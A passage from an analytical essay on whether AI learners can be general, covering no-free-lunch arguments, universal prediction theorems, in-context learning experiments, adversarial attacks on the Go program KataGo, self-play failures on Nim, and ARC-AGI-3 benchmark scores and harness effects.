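Hibbard tries to avoid some of these problems by considering only finite environments. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would make it a machine with a finite number of states. He gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, provided that they never return to an earlier state during the test. Under these conditions every agent has the same intelligence. For example, if the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent scores 0.5.

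The proof pairs environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent can reach that state only once, so it cannot learn from earlier steps which of the two environments it is in. Across all environments, every reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent does.

This no-free-lunch theorem shows that making the world finite isn't enough, but like the earlier ones it relies on equal weights, so it doesn't show that weighting by program length fails. Hibbard's solution is to write environments as programs in an ordinary programming language and set a minimum and maximum program length. He wants the language to include arithmetic because this makes the environments more like the physical world, where similar situations tend to have similar outcomes. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it isn't neutral, because the language was chosen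 to suit our world.

Hernández-Orallo describes an alternative to equal and universal weights, which is to weight solutions instead of problems. Every solution at a given level of difficulty counts equally, and the score combines a range of difficulties. Under this scheme, some agents can be better than others in general. The result still depends on how one writes solutions down and which difficulties one includes.

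### Accessibility instead of simplicity

In the newest reply, Ebtekar and colleagues give up on finding an absolute standard of simplicity and start from everything an observer can already access, such as stored files, software and the web. They call this the observer's "information vantage point" and formalize it as a universal computer that can look things up in a body of data q. The new prior, M^q, is the probability that a random program that can consult q produces a given output.

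A program's length now measures how hard it is for the observer to access a method. A short command can download a large language model, so the model is accessible even though its full description takes billions of bits. This also reduces the problem of choosing a computer, because if the observer has access to a more suitable one, q contains an interpreter for it, and a short program can find and use that interpreter.

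Their Theorem 3 compares the universal predictor with any rival. Let p be the rival's code, x the data, and L the total penalty. Then

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + c.

I^q(p : x) is the information that p contains about x beyond what is in q. It equals the number of bits that someone who already has q would save in describing x if they also had p. The constant c depends only on the reference computer.

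The proof starts with a universal predictor that can read p as well as q. This predictor can simulate the rival, so its penalty exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Taking p away raises the penalty by exactly the number of bits that p saved, which is I^q(p : x).

Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 evenly matched games next season. A program that happens to contain all the results has a penalty of zero, while M^q has a penalty of about 1,000 bits. By the theorem, this gap comes from the results already in the program's code. A second theorem shows that nobody can reliably create such an advantage, because a program of r bits, even one that uses random numbers, produces on average at most r bits of information about the data, plus a constant.

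Earlier bounds used the rival's total complexity instead. If a rival's code included a huge table of random numbers unrelated to the data, those bounds would allow it a huge advantage. The new bound doesn't, because the table contains almost no information about the data. The theorem also doesn't require the world to be simple or computable, and it holds even if an adversary chooses x.

### What remains relative

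Ebtekar and colleagues claim that M^q is optimal in Sterkenburg's sense, meaning that no realistic alternative will predict substantially better. They do not claim that it is reliable, meaning that it will predict accurately.

The theorem answers one version of the relativity claim. If generality means low regret against every accessible method, the bound holds on every problem, and nobody has to specify a distribution over problems. But the result still depends on q, because two observers with different information have different universal predictors and different sets of accessible methods. So anyone who says a predictor is "as good as any" must still specify an observer's information, though not a class of problems.

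Putting all possible information into q does not remove the qualifier. Ebtekar and colleagues explain why using Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible 410-page book. One of the books contains next season's results, but directions to that book would be about as long as the results themselves. Because the library contains everything equally, it gives no reason to prefer one prediction over another, which is the same problem as with the uniform prior.

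Still, calling a system general relative to what it knows is less arbitrary than calling it general relative to a task distribution. Someone who wants a system to look general can choose a distribution that suits it, but the system's information depends on its situation. Ebtekar and colleagues note that an AI program doesn't choose its own vantage point, because the engineers who build it determine what it can access.

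But the theorem doesn't account for how much computing prediction takes, which is a serious limitation for real learners. Suppose that q contains a cipher's instructions but not its 128-bit key. A rival with the key gains at most about 128 bits over M^q, plus a constant, even on a billion bits of output, because M^q can in effect try every key. A feasible learner without the key can only guess. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that, with unlimited computing, even Plato might have discovered the transformer. They think that frontier AI systems roughly approximate M^q, but the theorem sets no limit on how far a feasible system falls behind.

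The theorem also covers only prediction, so it does not protect an agent from a dogmatic prior. The agent may predict what it observes very well and still be badly wrong about the results of actions it never takes.

Even for prediction, a learner can be optimal from its vantage point without being able to do many things. An ideal learner with almost nothing in q would make the best use of whatever it saw, but at first it could not diagnose an illness or translate a sentence. A hospital choosing between that learner and a system trained on medical records would still have to decide which tasks it wanted done and how soon.

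## Whether training on one distribution can produce a general learner

No one can build the universal predictor, so people who want a broad learner train one on a large collection of tasks and hope that what it learns carries over to others. In some experiments, networks do learn to solve tasks they never trained on, even though a version of the no-free-lunch theorem suggests there is no basis for expecting this.

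### Learning to learn needs a bias too

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that using past problems to learn which bias suits the next one is itself a learning problem, so the counting proof applies to it too.

Suppose a learner will meet ten problems, each a way of labelling three inputs with 0 or 1. There are eight such labellings. The learner sees the first nine problems in full, and in all nine every input is labelled 1. The tenth problem could still be any of the eight labellings.

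In general, let F be the number of possible functions and r the number of problems still to come. Then Fʳ sequences of problems fit the record, and exactly Fʳ⁻¹ of them have any given function next. To prove this, we number the functions from 0 to F − 1. The list of problems is itself a function from positions in the list to these numbers, so the ordinary theorem applies to it with F possible labels. Learning how to learn to learn doesn't help, because the same numbering works at every level.

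The toy model of evolution has the same limit, since creatures drawn evenly from all functions do no better than chance on the fourth day. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that selection in this model is formally the same as Bayesian updating, with the initial population as the prior.

Experience can turn a very slight bias in the first population into a strong one, although it cannot create a bias where there is none. Suppose that one creature in a million is a special type that computes f(x) = x, and that the rest are an even sample. After three days, one in 6,859 of the rest is alive, and the special type makes up only 0.7% of the survivors. About 5.9% of the population survives the fourth day, barely more than the 5.3% expected by chance. But after six days, each with a different input, only one in 47 million of the rest is left. The special type now makes up 98% of the population, and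 nearly all of the population survives the seventh day.

Ebtekar and colleagues think that chemistry gave life a bias toward functions that small circuits can compute. Molecules can spontaneously form simple computing machines, so these functions would have been more common from the start. This is plausible, but it is a claim about our world that a counting argument cannot establish.

An even weaker bias is to assume that all the problems come from one unchanging source. In the example with ten problems, suppose the learner assumes that each problem is drawn independently from some fixed distribution over the eight labellings, and initially gives equal probability to every such distribution. By an extension of Laplace's rule for the urn, nine identical problems raise the probability that the tenth will match them from 1/8 to 10/17, or about 59%. Baxter's results on learning a bias also assume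 a single source. This assumption fails when a system trained on one distribution has to work on another.

### Three procedures that fit the same data

A system's training distribution determines which tasks it trains on and how often. The procedure it learns can work on a much wider range of tasks.

Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 commands such as "print 37+48", each with its output, and that no number has more than three digits. A lookup table can store all 10,000 answers, but it can't answer the other 990,000 possible sums. An addition algorithm, which adds the digits column by column and carries, gets all one million right and also works on hundred-digit numbers. But if it ignores the sign between the numbers, it will answer "print 37*48" with 85. An interpreter, which parses the command and executes it according to what each symbol means, will print 1,776.

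All three procedures fit the training data perfectly, so only a bias can decide among them. A preference for short descriptions would rule out the table. Its 10,000 entries take about 30 bits each, or 300,000 bits, while a program for addition might take a few thousand. With only ten examples, the table would take 300 bits and probably be the shortest of the three. More examples can therefore lead a learner with this bias to a procedure that works on hundred-digit numbers, even though none of the examples has more than three digits.

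The interpreter is harder to learn. If the symbol * never appears in the training data, an interpreter that treats it as multiplication fits the data no better than one that treats it as subtraction. The learner needs examples of every symbol but not of every combination. A language with seven instructions has about 80 quadrillion programs that are 20 instructions long. A learner that has worked out what each instruction does can run any of these programs, given enough time, while a table would need a separate entry for each.

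The no-free-lunch theorems don't limit how well an interpreter follows complete instructions, because complete instructions leave nothing to guess. But if a user gives the interpreter a few examples instead, it has to infer which program produced them, and that requires a bias toward some programs over others.

### How many tasks a network needs

Experiments can test whether real training produces something more like a table or more like an algorithm. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. To make an example, the researchers drew eight random inputs, multiplied each by the corresponding hidden number, and added the products and a little noise to get the output. The network saw up to 16 examples and had to predict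 each output from its inputs and the examples before it. Its weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn the task from the examples alone, which is called in-context learning.

The researchers varied the number of hidden lists used in training and drew all of them from the same bell curve. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. They compared its predictions with those of two other methods. The memorising method assumes that the hidden list is one of the training lists and weights each by how well it fits the examples, which makes it the best possible method on the training tasks. The best possible method on new lists is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line or its equivalent in more dimensions, which here assumes only that the list came from the bell curve.

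With up to about 64 training lists, the network matched the memorising method and did badly on new lists. With more lists, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training longer on the same lists depended on a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Longer training made the network more like the memorising method just below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where it also did about as well as ridge regression on new lists. A smaller network with four layers had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 lists.

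The training data alone can't explain why the network learned the broader solution, because the memorising method would have had a lower training error. Something in the architecture or the training method favoured the broader solution. Lack of storage probably isn't the whole explanation, since the 32,768 lists contain about 262,000 numbers and a network of this design has roughly 1.6 million weights. The network also beat a version of the memorising method that the researchers had blurred to imitate imperfect memory. Capacity did matter, though, since making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but also made the network somewhat less accurate.

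The threshold also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers required roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 training tasks. Covering the space of possible lists with examples would take exponentially more tasks as the lists got longer, so the network must have learned something other than a dense table of examples.

This is good evidence that training on finitely many tasks can produce a procedure that works on infinitely many. But the new lists came from the same bell curve as the old ones, and every task was linear. The network generalised from a sample of tasks to the distribution they were drawn from, but the experiment doesn't show that it could learn nonlinear tasks. Raventós and colleagues suggest that language models might likewise solve many tasks unlike their training text, but note that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks and count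 them.

### Training on random programs

If a network can generalise to the distribution behind its training tasks, an obvious next step is to make that distribution as broad as possible. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this by generating training data from random programs in a language of seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. They then trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, to predict the next symbol without seeing the program. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, and the largest transformer had six layers. In theory, if training finds the best weights, a network trained this way approaches Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on the programs, the data and the network all go to infinity.

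Larger networks generally predicted better. On new random-program output of up to 256 symbols, the training limit, all of the networks beat a benchmark that the researchers computed from the programs themselves. The researchers call this benchmark loose. The networks made larger errors on the output of longer programs.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested these networks on 15 algorithmic tasks that the networks had not been trained on, such as reversing a string and adding binary numbers. The transformers transferred best, but the researchers describe the gain in accuracy as small. One likely reason is that only about one in 5,000 random programs produced anything other than a regular pattern. Choosing instructions with unequal probabilities increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137, and the researchers prove that, under mild conditions, such a change keeps the prior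 universal. With a finite amount of training, however, the choice of probabilities still determines which data a network is trained on. The researchers add that text written by people suits human tasks much better than the output of random programs does.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, generated training data by passing random characters through neural networks with random weights, which add enough structure to make the output partly predictable. Bloem trained transformers on this data alone and tested them on six simple datasets. The transformers beat chance on all six, and larger ones did better. On some datasets they also beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from at most the five before it, but on others they did not, even where a better solution was known to exist. When Bloem trained the transformers further on real data,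 they learned faster and generalised better than models without the random pretraining.

Bloem answers the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming only that some computation with random input produced the data. The class of computations can include every program that runs in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time exploding as the input grows), and drawing samples from it is still practical. But sampling from the class is much easier than predicting its output. The class includes ciphers with random keys, so as far as anyone knows, even a learner trained on every kind of feasible computation would do badly on part of its own training distribution.

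Work from 2026 extends this approach. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a system by Cowsik and colleagues in which the generator of random programs evolves together with the network. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner for such data, which assigns probabilities to universal priors as well as to hypotheses. According to the paper, this ideal is as incomputable as Solomonoff's, so it may be of little practical help.

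### Good on average, bad on rare tasks

Real training at best comes close to the ideal predictor for its training distribution. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) measures the remaining gap by η, the expected number of extra bits of penalty the trained predictor incurs over a whole sequence from that distribution. The extra squared error, averaged over tasks by their training weights, is at most η × ln 2. If η is 0.01, this bound is about 0.007, which is negligible.

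The error on a particular task can still be very large. Suppose a sequence begins in a way that has a probability of one in a million under the training distribution, and almost all of that probability comes from one task, whose continuation is fixed. The ideal predictor would soon be nearly certain of each bit. If we change our predictor to forecast 50% for each of the next 10,000 bits, each forecast adds at most one bit of loss. Only one in a million sequences begins this way, so the change adds at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 to η. The predictor is still almost perfect on average, but on this task those 10,000 forecasts are no better than chance.

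Li and Teng also prove a bound for changes in the distribution. If no task has more than C times its training weight in the new distribution, the average extra squared error, compared with the ideal predictor for the new distribution, is at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

With η = 0.01, this is about 9 when C is 100 and about 129 when C is 10,000. A blind guess about a bit that is in fact certain adds 0.5 by their measure, so these figures correspond to about 18 and 258 blind guesses. If the new distribution contains a task that had no weight in training, no finite C exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

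These bounds describe the worst case, and a trained network might spread its errors more evenly than the constructed example does. But Li and Teng cite earlier studies of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. In those studies, average accuracy improved while accuracy on rare groups fell. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model does well on any particular rare task.

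Li and Teng treat departures from the ideal predictor as a source of error, but in the regression experiment such a departure made the network more general. The ideal predictor for a finite set of training lists is the memorising method, so a perfectly trained network would have matched it and failed on new lists. Whether imperfect training helps or hurts depends on how the network departs from the ideal, which is partly determined by the architecture and training method.

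### Do frontier systems approximate universal induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues offer several pieces of what they call preliminary evidence that frontier systems roughly approximate universal induction. One is that these systems can now represent a much wider range of computations. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps comes closer to being able to run any program than one that must answer at once. But a system that can represent a program won't necessarily prefer it when it fits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about the theorems that neural networks can approximate any function, since histograms can too.

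Their evidence for a preference is that networks seem biased towards simple functions even before training. They also cite experiments in which researchers picked weights at random until a network fitted its training data, and the resulting networks generalised well. This suggests that much of the preference comes from the architecture rather than the training method. The preference also fits the regression experiment, where a network favoured a short general rule over a long list although the list had a lower training error. But a preference for some kinds of simple function is much narrower than a preference for all short programs.

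In-context learning's resemblance to Bayesian inference also supports their view, but only weakly, because a Bayesian learner can have a very narrow prior. The memorising method, for example, was Bayesian, and it failed on every new list that wasn't close to an old one.

Ebtekar and colleagues note that convolutional networks replaced image-recognition methods with hand-designed features, and then largely gave way to architectures with even less built-in structure. Goldblum and colleagues observe that transformers now handle many tasks that each used to have its own specialised method. These more general methods should not have worked so well if every domain needed its own bias. But training sets grew enormously over the same period, so some of the bias that engineers used to build in may now come from the data.

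Ebtekar and colleagues are careful about what networks trained on random programs show, though these networks might seem to provide the most direct evidence on this question. Even if the training sequences come from a universal prior, fitting them does not determine what a network will do on other sequences. Good performance on new sequences must therefore be partly due to a bias the network had before training. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend looking for that bias in untrained networks.

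Large networks probably have a broad and useful bias, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are close to universal. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues found that transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols predicted simple kinds of data very well at that length but failed at 1,024 symbols. An ideal universal predictor would improve as the sequence got longer. These were small models from 2024, and their failure may be due more to how they represent positions than to transformers in general, but it shows that a network can closely match an ideal predictor within its training range and not outside it.

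### What decides how far learning carries

The variety of the training tasks can matter more than the amount of data. In the regression experiment, extra data made the network better at new tasks when there were enough different lists, but worse when there were somewhat too few. A developer who doubles a dataset by collecting more of the same may therefore get a more accurate specialist. Whether the tasks share parts also matters, because a learner can recombine instructions it has seen but can't work out the meaning of a new one.

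The weight that training gives to each kind of task also matters, and developers can change it, though only for tasks someone has thought to include. Suppose they train a model further on a mixture of its original data and data for a rare family of tasks, with η again 0.01. If the rare family makes up 1% of the mixture, Li and Teng's bound on the extra error is about 9 for that family and 0.03 for the original tasks. If it makes up half, both bounds are about 0.9. The guarantee for the rare family depends on its share of the new mixture, not on how rare it was before.

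Architecture determines which procedures a network can carry out and influences which ones it learns. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time, did best on the longer sequences in Grau-Moya and colleagues' tests, although the largest transformer did at least as well at the training length. Depth also limits what a network can do. If a network imitates one step of a program per layer, it needs about 1,000 layers to imitate 1,000 steps. A network with six layers has to find a shortcut, if there is one, or write out intermediate results and read them back in.

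More computing can make up for some missing data. Bloem describes random pretraining as a way to trade computing for data, since a developer can generate as much structured data as their computing allows without collecting any. More computing also makes it possible to train larger networks, which predicted better in both sets of experiments with generated data. But it can't determine what an unseen symbol means, and no realistic amount would recover a cipher's key.

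Training on one distribution sometimes produces a learner that works far beyond the examples it saw. How far it works is hard to predict from the training data, because a lookup table, an addition algorithm and an interpreter can all fit the same data equally well. To tell them apart, someone has to test them on longer numbers and new commands.

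## How AI systems perform on unfamiliar and adversarial problems

Researchers have given unfamiliar problems to systems much stronger than the small networks trained on random programs. Some of these systems lose at games that an amateur or a short program can win. Others have improved very quickly on games designed to be unfamiliar.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network, trained on games the program plays against itself, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then looks ahead from those suggestions. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move.

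In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a network solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not access the weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits, a setting at which a single move takes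 over an hour even on high-end home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often did not predict the loss until one move before the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. These players therefore cannot all be ranked on a single scale of strength.

The ring attack, unlike a diagonal sequence, needed a copy of its target only while the adversary was training. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He could win even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against, so a whole family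 of programs shares the weakness. The weakness counts against them by the standard of optimality because many much weaker players handle the same positions correctly.

Defences have helped only partly. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The old adversary then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more:

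- Training on known attack positions. By May 2024, KataGo had practised on many more of these positions. A new ring attack still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.
- Repeated rounds of attack and defence. After nine rounds, the final adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
- A different architecture. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The researchers trained a Go program on a vision transformer instead, and it reached roughly the level of top human players. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

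The last result makes it unlikely that the bias of convolutional networks is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a program that only plays itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way. They also found a new attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, but it works less well against deeper search. Most of the reliable attacks are variations on the ring. KataGo's developer says the same about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. KataGo therefore seems to have one persistent weakness and perhaps a few others. It still plays superhuman Go against opponents who don't know about them.

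### A short rule that self-play misses

Cyclic positions are hard to describe exactly, but the winning rule for the game of Nim fits in a few lines. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A winning move leaves an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 (1, 11, 101, 111 and 1001 in binary), the ones column has five 1s and the eights column has one. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes every column even, and any reply will make at least one column odd.

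The parity of a count is whether it is odd or even. Parity is hard to learn gradually because partial information is useless. If one digit in a column is hidden, nobody can tell from the other digits whether the column is even. In chess or Go, by contrast, a player who sees only half the board can usually still tell something about who is ahead.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program on Nim using the method of AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play. The program's network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones with 90% accuracy with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50%, which is chance level, with seven.

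Search did not always make up for this. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight. As the search grew from 64 simulated lines of play to more than four million, the share that began with the winning move kept falling.

Two control experiments suggest that parity is a large part of the problem. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table. On five heaps, the table chose the best move about twice as often as the network, but it was no better at judging who was winning. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps, which removes the need for parity, and the network found the best strategy within ten rounds of training. The second control is weaker than it looks, because taking one counter at a time is then always right, which would be easy to learn even if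 parity were no obstacle. Zhou and Riis also used a small network and at most 100 simulations per move in training, and they say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim.

A network can represent the rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights encode it directly, without training, and which is exact on all 512 positions of a three-heap game. Finding such weights by self-play is harder. One reason is that self-play labels every position in a game by the final result, so a late blunder can put the wrong label on earlier positions. In *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), Zhou and Riis report that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing parity at random.

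Performance also depends on the network's input. According to Queen Mary University of London's demonstration page *NIM*, a model given only the current position tends to stay near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn a local rule. For example, suppose every binary column has an even number of 1s, and the opponent then cuts a heap from 5 to 3, or from 101 to 011 in binary. This changes the fours and twos columns, so the reply has to make those two columns even again, which doesn't require counting the 1s in all the heaps.

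A program that solves simultaneous equations can recover a parity rule like Nim's from a modest number of correctly labelled examples. Nim is therefore not a hidden-key problem, and failure at it is a real limitation of this kind of training.

In Chomp, players take bites from a rectangular chocolate bar and try to avoid the poisoned corner. On a square bar, the first player can win by leaving two equal arms that meet at the poison, then copying the opponent's moves on the opposite arm. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that self-play agents always chose the best move from winning positions on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 bars. On 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 bars, they did so only 60.9% and 47.4% of the time. These bars lack the symmetry that the copying strategy needs, and no equally simple strategy is known for them.

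### Common and rare ciphers

A problem that is unfamiliar to a language model can be a slight variation on a familiar one. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". There are 25 such ciphers, and the same procedure decodes them all. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on tasks that appear often in internet text, even when the rare versions were no more complex. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on every other shift.

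GPT-4's average depends heavily on how the shifts are weighted. It is below 15% if all 25 shifts count equally, but at least 45% if the three common shifts make up 90% of the messages.

A model that had learned the general procedure should have done about equally well on every shift, so GPT-4 had apparently learned something narrower. But GPT-4 came out before OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, and its scores are a poor guide to what such models can do. This kind of reasoning made a large difference, at least on puzzles like those in the ARC benchmarks.

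### Games without instructions

The ARC benchmarks grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released the third in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out how the game works and what counts as winning.

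The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, so that knowledge of the world helps as little as possible. Twenty-five games are public, and the other 110 are private and designed to be harder than the public ones and unlike them. To check that the games differed from each other, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of them and be at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the two games were probably too similar.

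ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. A typical person may not complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The scores also need careful interpretation because they depend on efficiency. For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize divides the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the system used and squares the result, with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 30% could therefore come from completing most levels inefficiently or from completing fewer levels efficiently.

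When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best system was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% (as restated in April). In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16%, a figure repeated by Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another in September. Both scores were on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

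The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that passes the screen to the model, sends its moves back and controls what it can see of earlier turns. In July, OpenAI had examined ARC Prize's harness and found two reasons OpenAI's models did badly. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

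ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Astra's best score is 62.7% on the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its best score is 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long conversations. These two scores come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, because at the highest setting the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scores 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best score on the Standard harness.

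Much of the difficulty in the standard test therefore seems to come from managing notes rather than understanding new games. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under the standard conditions, and only those conditions give a fair comparison between companies. But human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move, so the other harness is arguably closer to what people faced. On that harness, Astra at its highest setting took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize writes that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

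The Provider Adapter is at least a general tool, with nothing in it specific to these games. In one of ARC Prize's early tests, a harness designed with particular games in mind raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but this is unverified and would mean little if it concerned the public games. To show why, ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

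Even on the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. The low scores from March are therefore no longer evidence that such systems can't learn an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

### What would count against the thesis

A sceptic can reply that Astra succeeded because the games resembled something in its training data, and an admirer of KataGo can reply that the ring attack doesn't count because it is adversarial. Either might be right. But if such replies are always available, "in distribution" and "adversarial" mean little more than "solved" and "failed", and no result can count against the claim that learners succeed only on the kinds of problem they trained on.

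This is a problem for the empirical claim that performance falls as problems move away from the training data. The relativity claim is about what "this system is general" has to specify before it can be true or false, so benchmark results can neither refute nor support it.

Independent evidence sometimes supports the sceptic's reply. ARC Prize noticed that on the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. ARC Prize infers that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, and suspects that frontier models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether by accident or design. ARC Prize's report on Astra offers no comparable evidence about the new games, so a sceptic who thinks Astra had effectively seen them before would need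 to find some.

A fair test has to fix the class of problems before anyone sees the results. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", who gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, from an "expert", who finds the best move in any position that can arise. Take a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. A player who opens by removing the heap of two has already won, because every later move removes a single counter. That player is a champion after learning one move. An expert also has to know whether the number of single counters left beside the heap of two is odd or even, however many there are. KataGo isn't a champion in this sense, because the ring attack can beat it from an ordinary empty board, though its results against other opponents had suggested that it was close to one.

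The test also needs a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on how well the system does. The cipher experiment had one, because researchers can estimate how common each shift is in ordinary text without running the model. It also kept the task's difficulty roughly constant, so a fall in accuracy could not simply mean that the rare versions were harder. ARC Prize's check on shared solutions is a reasonable measure of how much its games differ from one another, but it doesn't compare them with a model's training data. A release date after a model's knowledge cutoff doesn't guarantee that a game is unfamiliar either. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's cutoff, but the training data may well have included a great deal about the first game.

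The description has to include everything the system may use, including its memory, tools and budget. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from January, listed memory among the abilities that the new benchmark would require. The organisers' April paper leaves memory out of the test's four main components and says that official scores will not use a harness. By September they had decided to report two kinds of score. They label both clearly and had good reasons for the change, but it came after OpenAI had shown how much the harness mattered. Because nobody had decided beforehand whether a model should have to rely on its own visible notes, people can now cite whichever score suits their argument.

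A test that allows an adversary should also limit what the adversary can do. Go is too complex for perfect play, so any fixed program presumably loses to something, and we learn little from the mere existence of a winning opponent. Tseng and colleagues therefore defined robustness in ways that a program could meet without playing perfectly. It should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, beating it should take a lot of computing, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. By this standard, an attack is informative if it takes less than 5% of the computing used to train its target, or if a person can learn it from game records.

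Finally, both sides have to say what result would change their minds. A sceptic might predict that a system which completes 95% of familiar games will complete fewer than half of a set of unfamiliar ones that people find equally easy. If it completes 90% of the unfamiliar games, the prediction has failed, and the sceptic can't reclassify them as familiar. ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 games. A set of that size would be more than enough to detect a fall that large, but much less useful for finding rare failures.

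## Whether human intelligence is general

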